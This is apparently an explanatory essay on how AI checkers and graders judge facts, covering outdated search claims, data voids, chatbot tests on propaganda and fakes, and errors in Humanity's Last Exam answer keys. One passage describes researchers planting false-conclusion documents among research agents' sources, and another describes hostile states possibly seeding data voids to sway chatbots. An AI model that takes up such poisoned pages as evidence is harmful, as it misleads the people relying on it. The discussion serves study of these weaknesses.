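Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. Models either answered a question about the fact or checked a current or outdated claim about it. In the main comparison, seven model configurations used the same ten saved search results for both tasks.

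Six of the seven configurations were less accurate at checking than at answering, some slightly and some by a lot. Google's small model gemma-4-31b got 92% right when answering but 77% when checking, even though a coin flip would get about half of the checks right. So checking a claim isn't automatically easier than answering the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own live search, was more accurate at checking (97.5%) than at answering (93.5%).

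Even Luna sometimes accepted an outdated claim. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, it searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old page on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Part of the problem was how models read the search results, which often included the newer information. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page among the search results, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes, but it accepted none when the page was already in its prompt.

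Walters and colleagues also checked whether errors recurred when the search results changed. On questions where Luna had given an outdated answer with live search, models using the saved results gave an outdated answer 13% of the time, compared with 5% on other questions. The errors were related, but most did not recur. This suggests that different search results can help a grader, although the test did not give a grader another model's wrong answers to check.

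In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents supporting a false conclusion among the sources available to research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. In the agent system where they tested remedies, 60–76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the language model. A second agent, running on the same model, checked each completed report claim by claim against its sources and corrected it. This lowered the range to 20–58%.

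So a checker with the same sources removed some errors but left many. Zhu and colleagues suspect it sometimes found the planted document again and accepted it. They wrote these documents to be convincing, so ordinary web pages might mislead a checker less often.

Seeing the original answer can also influence a checker. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave models passages that contained the right answer. Nvidia's small model Nemotron was 16 points less accurate when the conversation also included its own earlier wrong answer, stated confidently. OpenAI's o3 pipeline gives its grader the full original response, so a similar effect is possible there, though o3 is a different model and grades an answer instead of revising its own.

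Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests. If *k* judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth about 2.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, even without web search, a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake. Giving all the judges the same search engine would probably raise the correlation further.

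For Hindi news, changing where the grader looks may therefore help more than adding another model. It could search in Hindi from a server in India, or read the local outlets directly. Pagadala and colleagues' results suggest that the grader should also receive the relevant passage, not just a link. When the researchers put the right page first in the search results, the models often didn't open it. Accuracy was 51 points higher for the small model Qwen3.5 and 22 points higher for Nemotron when the prompt included a passage that settled the question than when it included one that didn't.

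## False stories checked by chatbots soon after they spread

Every question in the BBC test had an answer that a journalist had already published. But when a false story is new, the only pages about it may be those spreading it. Journalists don't report that a mayor is still in office, for example, until someone claims that the mayor has resigned. A refutation comes later, if anyone thinks the story is worth refuting. Until then, a checker will find pages that support the story and none that contradict it.

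### Data voids

Such a gap is usually called a "data void". Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft chose the name after he and the researcher danah boyd noticed people building up material around unfamiliar search terms to attract curious searchers, according to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies the name to search terms for which the relevant material is scarce, missing or seriously flawed. Most of these terms do little harm because hardly anyone searches for them, but breaking news can lead many people to search for one within minutes.

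Few people had searched for the small Texas town of Sutherland Springs before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had linked the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa, and the rumor had reached the first page of search results. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the rumor to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution, so anyone who read only the results page saw a well-known magazine apparently blaming Antifa. A checker that reads only search snippets, as the Urdu one did, would also have found support for the rumor.

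Golebiewski and boyd argue that fixing a data void requires someone to publish reliable information, because if bad pages are only removed, new ones can easily take their place.

### False claims that nothing contradicts

Often nobody ever publishes a direct contradiction of a false story. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a claim that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Reliable outlets would probably have reported this if it were true, but because it was false, no document stated that vaccine production would spare the sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a mistaken belief that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

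Glockner and colleagues examined how the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 false claims, and set aside 25 that depended on things like doctored images or scam pages. The fact-checkers had found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 of the other 75 cases. In 49 cases they relied on knowing the claim's source, for example by showing that it was satire or that it didn't support the claim. A tax law that never mentions spying on bank accounts refutes a claim about such spying only if you know that the claim was based on that law. In five more cases, the fact-checkers rejected the claim because no trustworthy evidence supported it.

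A checker that receives only the text of a claim can't easily do this kind of work. Tests can hide this problem because they often let the checker find an answer someone else has already worked out. MultiFC, a large collection of fact-checked claims, includes Google results for each claim. For about 70% of its false claims, Glockner and colleagues found results that came from a fact-checking article or repeated its verdict. A small model trained on the PolitiFact claims got 59% of verdicts right when such results were present and 26% when they were not. Finding an existing fact check is useful, but a checker can't do that for a story no one has checked yet.

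They also read the search results for 100 false claims for which their software had found no fact check. Only 15 of these claims had original evidence against them. For 35, the results included other misinformation that at least partly supported the claim.

These figures suggest how high the false support rate might be for a new story. Suppose that half the claims in circulation are true and that the checker finds support for 80% of the true ones. Then 98% of supported claims are true if the false support rate is 2%, but only 70% are true if it is 35%. A judge that distrusts poor sources should do better than this, but one that reads only snippets might not.

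Claims invented for tests differ from false stories that actually spread in how soon there is evidence to check them. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write true, false and undecidable claims about 737 world news events from November 2025. Human reviewers then decided whether the evidence available at three points in time was enough to judge each claim. Excluding the claims written to be undecidable, about 24% could be settled from what was online three days before the headline, 96% by the day of the headline and 99% three days later.

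The false claims were settled as quickly as the true ones. But the model had written them from news reports, so most probably contradicted something already published. False stories that spread in the real world often concern things about which nothing reliable has been published.

### Full Fact's questions before and after its own checks

Two tests published in August 2026 used false stories that had actually spread. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini about fakes and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published its own checks. It recorded 39 major errors in five months.

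Many of the errors involved pictures and videos. Grok accepted an AI-generated video of a small boat crossing the English Channel as real, and both Grok and ChatGPT said footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Some errors involved only text. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated that the King had intervened in London's affairs.

The table shows four fakes that at least one model still got wrong after Full Fact had published its check.

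| Fake | Models wrong before the check | Models still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video of a 2025 Unite the Kingdom march, presented as the 2026 march | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
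| AI video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok | Grok |

Even for these persistent cases, the number of wrong answers fell from 12 to five. The chatbots stopped making errors about some other fakes entirely, including a picture of a broken window in a Ryanair cabin. They corrected that error after Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* pointed out that the picture didn't match real photographs of the damage. The checks may not be the only reason for the improvement, since other outlets could have refuted the same fakes and the companies could have updated their products.

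Chatbots can also wrongly flag real material as fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly labeled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. The false part was the caption people were sharing with it.

The chatbots did much better on subjects with plenty of official information. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested several chatbots with the same 22 questions, on matters such as voter ID and asylum support, every day for ten weeks. No model repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive questions. The chatbots more often erred by presenting outdated information as current.

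### Foreign propaganda in chatbots and search engines

The other test had more favorable results. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories online, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They chose 15 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each, they wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading question that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

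In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR ran them through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and also collected the AI summaries that the first three display above their results.

To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyze its premise or sources accurately at some point, and reach the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. In one case, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

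The comparison with search engines used a lower standard, under which an answer failed only if it did not challenge the story at all. A page of search results passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. This is impressive because a chatbot has to commit to an answer, while a search engine can leave the reader to choose among the links.

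Overall, the AI summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but they failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked the story for most questions, Bing's for fewer than half, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for under half of the 30 questions, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 summaries. Microsoft says its AI answers are based on search results. If a summary draws on only one page of results, it may repeat a false story even when one of the links refutes it. A chatbot can search again, which may be why it does better, but NPR did not test this.

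Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and that people rarely ask such questions. NPR describes one answer that was partly useful. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, but it came from a video impersonating the magazine. In its sixth paragraph, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation. That caveat is accurate, but many readers wouldn't read that far, and a grader that looked only for a reputable source might have accepted the claim.

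Some answers showed that chatbots can trace a claim to its source, which earlier systems could not do, according to Glockner and colleagues. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. A checker that can identify where a number came from doesn't need to find a page that contradicts it.

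### Why the two tests differ

The two results leave different impressions but don't contradict each other, since Full Fact counted errors and NPR measured a success rate. The age of the stories probably explains part of the difference. By mid-July, some of the false stories NPR tested were seven months old, and NewsGuard had written fact checks of all 15. Full Fact asked its first questions before it published its own check, when there may have been little else for the chatbots to find. Errors fell after the check was published, which fits this explanation.

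Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, similarly found in a working paper that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

The type of claim matters too. NPR's questions were about events, which a chatbot can look up by name. A picture of a crowd may come with no searchable names, so a chatbot may not find Full Fact's check even if one has been published. That would explain why some errors persisted.

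The models also differed. Full Fact included the aging Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while NPR used the most popular chatbots in the United States. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask the same chatbots about the same stories several times, starting in the first hours after the stories spread, and record when each refutation appeared.

Chatbots can differ widely on the same fake. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) describes an altered September 2026 photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping. Grok repeatedly called the photograph authentic and defended details such as the utensils in Elon Musk's hand. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence.

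The news site Gizmodo compared the picture with the original from the Getty photo agency, so decisive evidence existed. Copilot's answer was still reasonable for a checker that had not found the original, and it would at least have prompted a person to keep looking.

### Planted pages and missing pages

Some of the pages that mislead a checker may have been published for that purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence what chatbots say. The evidence that this works is mixed.

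Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found little sign that chatbots had been deliberately manipulated into repeating Kremlin disinformation. They tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) reports that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that such references can appear without manipulation, because there is little credible material on the subject.

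NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found much more repetition, with ten leading AI tools repeating false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard linked the increase to the adoption of live web search. The two projects used different claims and prompts, so the gap between 5% and 35% may reflect the questions more than the chatbots. NPR's more recent results suggest that web access now helps more often than it hurts, at least for stories that someone has already refuted.

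NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude, or it may have been able to find little else on those stories. Blocking known propaganda sites helps if they are crowding out good pages, but if there are no good pages, blocking leaves the checker without sources, and it should abstain.

Sometimes the page that debunks a story is in another language. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot had found the Turkish page and summarized it. But NPR and NewsGuard asked all their questions in English. NPR also mentions a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favorably when asked in Chinese, so chatbots might do worse on the same test in the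 languages of the countries behind the stories.

### Giving the model a volunteer's sources

If the problem is a shortage of good pages, giving the model the right ones should help. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. A note becomes public only after contributors with differing viewpoints rate it helpful.

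Singh and colleagues used a language model to turn helpful notes from 2025, and the posts they corrected, into 15,992 separate claims about politics or finance in five languages. They left out notes about pictures and videos. They counted a claim as false if the note refuted it and true if the note supported it. Three models with web search then judged the 3,578 test claims, first on their own and then with links to the sources cited in the notes.

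The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to true and false claims. With search alone, GPT-5-nano scored 75.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash 78.1 and Grok 4.3 83.8. The table shows how many points each score changed when the model also received the links.

| Claims | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, English | +0.3 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Politics, Spanish | −0.7 | +0.5 | +3.2 |
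| Politics, French | −1.3 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Politics, Japanese | +2.3 | −0.8 | +1.9 |
| Politics, Portuguese | +5.2 | +0.3 | +3.5 |
| Finance, English | +1.6 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Finance, Spanish | +0.1 | −2.1 | −4.5 |
| Finance, French | +3.4 | −5.4 | +1.8 |
| Finance, Japanese | +1.7 | −8.2 | −0.9 |
| Finance, Portuguese | +4.9 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| All claims | +1.5 | −0.7 | +2.0 |

The overall gains for GPT-5-nano and Grok are statistically significant, while Gemini's loss is not. All three models improved in only two groups, Portuguese politics and English finance. The largest losses are in small groups. Japanese finance has 127 claims, so Gemini's drop of eight points there is about ten claims.

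These gains are surprisingly small, given that the links had helped a volunteer settle the matter. One reason may be that the models searched months after the posts appeared, when their own searches could find corrections. Web search made a bigger difference than the links did, raising Grok's score by 12 points over reasoning without search. Even a perfect checker would appear to make some mistakes, because the labels matched an independent judgment of the facts 90% of the time in an audit.

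A link also helps only if the model uses it. Singh and colleagues measured how far each model's sources overlapped with the websites that volunteers had cited. With the links, the overlap rose from 0.62 to 0.94 for Grok and from 0.13 to 0.56 for GPT-5-nano, but stayed close to zero for Gemini. Grok also cited fewer pages per claim, 14 instead of 22, while GPT-5-nano cited slightly more. Singh and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from consulting the sources people trust. That is plausible, but three models is a small sample, and Gemini's overlap may be low partly because it often lists generic Google search addresses as sources.

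Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also describes research in which well-chosen evidence mattered more than a smarter model. In CommunityFact, however, the person who chose the evidence had already done most of the checking. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this. They propose training a small model on past notes to suggest which kinds of sources to consult about a new claim, so that checkers need not wait for a note. The model could direct a checker to a court's website or a company's filings within minutes of a rumor, if the court or company had already published something relevant.

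## Wrong answers in the science questions of Humanity's Last Exam

Grading a benchmark with an answer key requires no evidence from the web, because the grader only compares a model's answer with the one an expert supplied. But in specialist science, the expert's answer may rest on a handful of papers or an unpublished experiment, and few people can tell whether it is right.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is an unusually well-studied example. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the data company Scale AI created it when leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. It has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects. The organizers and several outside groups have since checked its answers.

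### How the organizers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed to the exam, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organizers' paper in *Nature*. Each submitted a question, a short answer and a rationale. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

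Before submitting a question, the contributor had to try it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. Every model had to fail if the question called for an exact answer, but one model was allowed to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees. Scale AI reported that the exam had 3,000 questions on its first public release, and the organizers later cut it to 2,500. About 450 of these are in chemistry, biology or medicine.

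The reviewers' main job was to improve the questions rather than check the answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a reviewer did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. The instructions suggested spending three to five minutes on each question. A reviewer can notice a vague question in that time, but may not be able to find the relevant paper in a narrow branch of chemistry. After the release, the organizers paid for reports of errors and checked each report by hand.

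Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that a web search could easily answer. This keeps the exam difficult for models with search tools, but it also means that a quick search finds little about the remaining questions. The grading model can't correct errors in the answer key either, because it is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the key. A tested model that corrects an expert's mistake therefore loses the point.

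### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors while testing its agents on the exam's biology and chemistry questions. In July 2025 it published an audit, reporting that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in those subjects.

According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, specialists in both fields evaluated the answers together with the contributors' rationales, and FutureHouse used its own AI research tools to help compare them with published work. FutureHouse then released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that both its tools and its experts had validated.

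FutureHouse calls the 3.7 points a 95% confidence interval, but that seems too narrow. A simple random sample would need about 580 questions to give such a small margin, and the exam has only about 450 in these fields, even counting those with images. Checking a large part of a small set reduces the margin, but 3.7 points is exactly one standard error for a sample of 150. If the figure is a standard error, the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 36%.

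### The rarest noble gas

One of the questions FutureHouse disputed asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The noble gases are the elements in the last column of the periodic table, such as helium, neon and radon. The answer key gives oganesson, element 118, which does not occur in nature. Physicists first made it in 2002, which is presumably why the question names that year. A model that considers only natural elements would probably answer radon instead.

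FutureHouse had several objections to the key:

- Experimenters have made only five atoms of oganesson and have measured none of its properties. Calculations predict that it would be a solid.
- Some chemists argue that it would be too reactive to count as noble.
- Published tables of the noble gases on Earth, including one from 2002, do not count oganesson as part of terrestrial matter.

A defender of the answer key could reply that chemists use "noble gas" for the whole column of the periodic table, and that an atom made in a laboratory counts as being on Earth. On that reading, oganesson is the right answer, but only for the time that an atom of it existed. An oganesson atom decays in about a millisecond, so the percentage was zero for practically all of 2002.

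The papers therefore show that specialists normally use the words differently, but not that the key is false on every reading. This is still a serious fault in the question, because the organizers told reviewers to insist on an "objectively correct, univocal answer". FutureHouse also objects that the question is trivia rather than research.

Another disputed question asks how long a single-dose ampule, a sealed glass container for a drug, remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The exam's answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the US Pharmacopeia, which sets the standard, as applying that limit to vials but not ampules, and an independent expert agreed that the right answer is to use an ampule immediately. Slides from a California pharmacy meeting can give the impression that the one-hour limit covers both. FutureHouse found that AI research tools often reach the exam's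 answer through those slides, so a grader with web access could easily have confirmed it.

According to the key for a third question, adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been seen feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found such records for related insects but none for snakeflies. The contributor mentioned several papers in the rationale, and FutureHouse conceded that someone might have recorded the behavior where a keyword search wouldn't find it. A failed search is much weaker evidence against a key than a pharmacy standard that contradicts it, because searches on this subject often fail.

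### Why hard questions collect wrong keys

FutureHouse blamed the exam's incentives. Contributors earned money and co-authorship for questions that models got wrong, and an error in the answer key is the easiest way for a good model's answer to be marked wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% of the answer keys are wrong. The models match the key on 90% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter removes 855 of them and keeps 95. The models match none of the 50 wrong keys, so the filter keeps all 50. The filter therefore raises the share of questions with a wrong key from 5% to about 34% (50 of 145).

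In general, if *e* is the share of submitted keys that are wrong and *a* is the models' accuracy on sound questions, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

*e* / [*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

The contributors need not become any more careless for this share to rise. It also rises as the models used for the filter improve:

| Models' accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Share of wrong keys |
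|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the published counts allow a rougher calculation for HLE itself. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, got past the models. If every attempt with a wrong key got past them, a final error rate of 18% to 29% would require wrong keys in only about 3% to 5% of all attempts. Specialists writing difficult questions in a hurry could plausibly make that many mistakes.

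The calculation leaves out several things. Contributors could change a question and try again, so not every attempt was a new question. The organizers encouraged such changes, for example adding answer choices, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The models could also give the same wrong answer as a contributor, in which case the filter would remove the question with the wrong key. Reviewers and bug reports also removed some errors. If they had caught half of the 50 wrong keys in the example, the final share would have been 21%.

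Removing searchable questions probably worked in the other direction. The organizers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it, and a person then deleted those that were easy to look up. This process could catch a question whose answer key agreed with the web, but it usually missed one whose key contradicted the web, because the model with search would give the web's answer and be marked wrong.

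### The organizers' reply

The organizers responded in a September 2025 revision of their preprint and again in the *Nature* paper. They prefer the term "expert disagreement rate" to "error rate" and estimate the rate at 15.4% for the whole public set.

That figure comes from two rounds of auditing. *Nature* gives the sample size as 200 questions per round, while Phan and colleagues give it as 300. Students from leading American universities audited the questions by solving them in full. When they found an apparent error, the organizers relayed it between them and the question's author until everyone agreed. After the first round, the organizers removed or revised questions with the same kinds of fault, then drew a new sample.

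"Humanity's Last Exam" reports a separate review of its biology, chemistry and health questions, prompted by FutureHouse's audit, that flagged about 18% of them. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which the paper describes as close to FutureHouse's method and result. So for about 7% of these questions, one expert objected but the full review upheld the answer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence that other qualified reviewers had looked for and missed, such as a decades-old paper confirming the answer.

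Counting by consensus is therefore more accurate than counting every objection, but it is biased toward the question's author, who takes part in the discussion and knows the most about the question. An author who is wrong may still get the others to give in, so the true error rate could be somewhat above 18%.

The organizers also point out that some questions come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may not confirm the answers. They included these questions deliberately, to test knowledge that isn't on the internet. This is a fair objection to an audit based on published papers. But an outsider can't tell an unpublished discovery from a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that every solution is unambiguous and easy to verify.

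Their last point concerns multiple-choice questions, where the task is sometimes to pick the most plausible option. Some outside reviewers instead looked for sources that supported the answer on its own. In the snakefly question, for example, drinking nectar might still be the best option even if nobody has documented snakeflies doing it. Most of the listed options involve species found only in New Zealand, where the contributor believed no snakefly had ever been seen.

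The organizers promised an updated version, HLE-Rolling, to take in corrections and new questions.

### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is the most thorough revision of the exam so far. A team at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its answer key and its rationale separately. Several models then tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. If strong models all failed a question, the team treated this as a warning sign and the specialists might look at it again, but agreement among models did not count as proof. Internal experts made the final decision and accepted a question only with positive evidence that it was sound.

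In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions without changing what each question was meant to test. Models could also generate proposals, and internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them. This stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
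| Revised and then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Not all of the 46% had wrong keys. Many revisions corrected only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others fixed notation. The change in scores better indicates how many questions had a fault that mattered. Seven models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or key had changed, and 8 to 12 points on the exam overall. For most of the models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so roughly a quarter of the text-only questions must have changed in a way that could affect the score.

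Zhai and colleagues give results by field for the 1,832 questions that failed the first stage. Of these, 59% of the biology and medicine questions had correct keys and 38% had wrong ones, and the figures for mathematics were nearly the same. In chemistry 67% of the keys were correct, and in computer science 65%. If biology and medicine questions failed the first stage at the same rate as the whole exam, about 28% of all biology and medicine keys were wrong, which is close to FutureHouse's 29%. The match may be partly luck, since the failure rate could differ by field.

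Some of the errors had little to do with thin evidence. One medical question involved a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye. Standard neuroanatomy places the cause in the midbrain, but the answer key placed it in another part of the brainstem. A chemistry question gave molecular masses that contradicted each other, so no answer could fit. With the correct masses, the unknown molecule weighs 1,501 daltons, which matches a fat called cardiolipin. A reviewer would probably have caught either error within half an hour.

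Physics was harder to settle. The team confirmed fewer than 30% of the physics answer keys that reached this point and left about two thirds or more undecided. Engineering and the humanities had similar results, but the repairs didn't cover those fields, so their questions went into the uncertain group more or less automatically. The 28% therefore partly reflects which specialists Alibaba had hired.

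A closer look at physics suggests that reviewers can often settle whether an answer is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 text-only physics questions that require several steps of reasoning and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The researchers also dropped 11 questions from their main study, some because they were ill-posed or self-contradictory. The 99 questions are not a random sample, but 16% is close to the organizers' own estimate of the error rate for the whole exam.

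Zhai and colleagues treat the higher scores as evidence that their corrections are right, but models helped to flag the faulty questions and suggest repairs, which weakens that evidence. Scores would also rise if the experts sometimes accepted a model's confident wrong answer. But the revision shows no sign of favoring Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which did not gain more than its rivals on the revised questions.

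Changing the answer key or wording of some questions reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error on them from 63 to 28. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy. Much of the model's apparent overconfidence on these questions therefore came from errors in the exam. Training it to be less sure of such answers would have taught it to doubt things it knew.

### What a contradicting paper proves

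A published paper that contradicts the answer key can itself be wrong. If five groups work on a protein, there may be only one paper on a given detail, and the question's writer may be the one who knows why its result failed to replicate. In a divided field, an auditor can find a paper against almost any answer, so "contradicted by the literature" is closer to the verdict "conflicting evidence" than to "refuted".

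FutureHouse also had an interest in the result, since it builds tools that read papers and it judged the exam by whether papers agreed with the answers. HLE Bio/Chem Gold likewise favors well-documented answers, because it includes only questions that FutureHouse's tools and experts could validate. This makes the set more reliable than the original exam but also easier for literature agents, and it excludes the kind of unpublished knowledge that the organizers wanted to test.

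Still, the main finding holds up well. The organizers had a strong incentive to find a low error rate, yet they got 25% when they counted roughly as FutureHouse had. Alibaba's team used different experts and also found that a large share of the biology answer keys were wrong. The ampule error is particularly hard to dispute because it concerns the wording of a standard that anyone can read. The audit caught mistakes that two rounds of expert review had missed, mainly because the auditors had enough time to check the answers.

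Probably between a fifth and a quarter of the chemistry and biology questions had a wrong answer in the key or no single right answer. If the figure is 20%, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 80% in these fields, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the experts' mistakes. Differences between strong models that score near 80% therefore mean very little. A developer who trained a model to match the original key would reward it for learning the errors.

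### Specialists grading literature agents

An exam with one short answer per question suits questions about settled facts. Researchers often ask a literature agent about unsettled matters, where a panel of specialists can grade the whole answer instead of comparing it with an answer key.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025) has the most careful design of this kind. It tested six AI systems on expert questions about high-temperature superconductivity, in which certain materials carry electric current without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have argued for decades about why this happens. General-purpose models could use their training and search the web, while the other systems had to base their answers on experimental papers that the experts had chosen.

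The specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They judged whether each answer gave a balanced account of competing views, covered the relevant facts, kept to the point and supported its claims with evidence. An agent can do well under such a rubric by reporting that the experiments conflict, which would earn nothing on HLE. The two settings also help to show whether a weak answer comes from a poor evidence store or from poor use of it.

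However, the researchers call the grading highly laborious and expensive, and argue that only world experts with long experience in the field can do it accurately. A narrow field may have a few dozen such people, most of whom are busy with other work.

A less expensive design uses a single grader. For *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery in Astrophysics* (2025), a cosmologist graded 945 answers, one from each of nine systems to each of 105 questions, against ideal solutions that experts had validated. The cosmologist marked an answer incorrect if it contained an error or left out any of the ideal solution's core ideas, so a true but incomplete answer got the same mark as a false one. Relying on a single grader may also be risky, since the HLE organizers' rate of flagged questions rose from 18% to 25% when one objection was enough to flag a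 question.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade answers on the same two-way scale. Asking the models to reason step by step first usually brought their grades closer to the human expert's. But a model that agrees with one cosmologist is applying that person's standard, and any mistakes in the ideal solutions carry over into its grades.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how domain experts used their own methods to evaluate systems that answer questions about scholarly papers. All of them checked the output against the papers. They were strict about numbers, tables and mathematics, and they designed questions to probe particular weaknesses. Most preferred a system that admitted it lacked the information to one that attempted an unreliable answer. HLE asks models to state their confidence, but its accuracy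 score gives no credit for declining to answer, even when the answer key is wrong and declining would have been sensible.

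## Facts on which the sources disagree

For some questions, no single answer agrees with every good source, but most of the argument over Humanity's Last Exam assumed that each question had one right answer. Good sources can disagree for three quite different reasons, and a judge that can only mark answers "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't show which one applies.

Sources may disagree because one of them is wrong. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a New Zealand marriage bill. A blog reported that 78 members of parliament voted for it at its first reading, while a news site reported 80. Parliament's record confirms that the number was 80.

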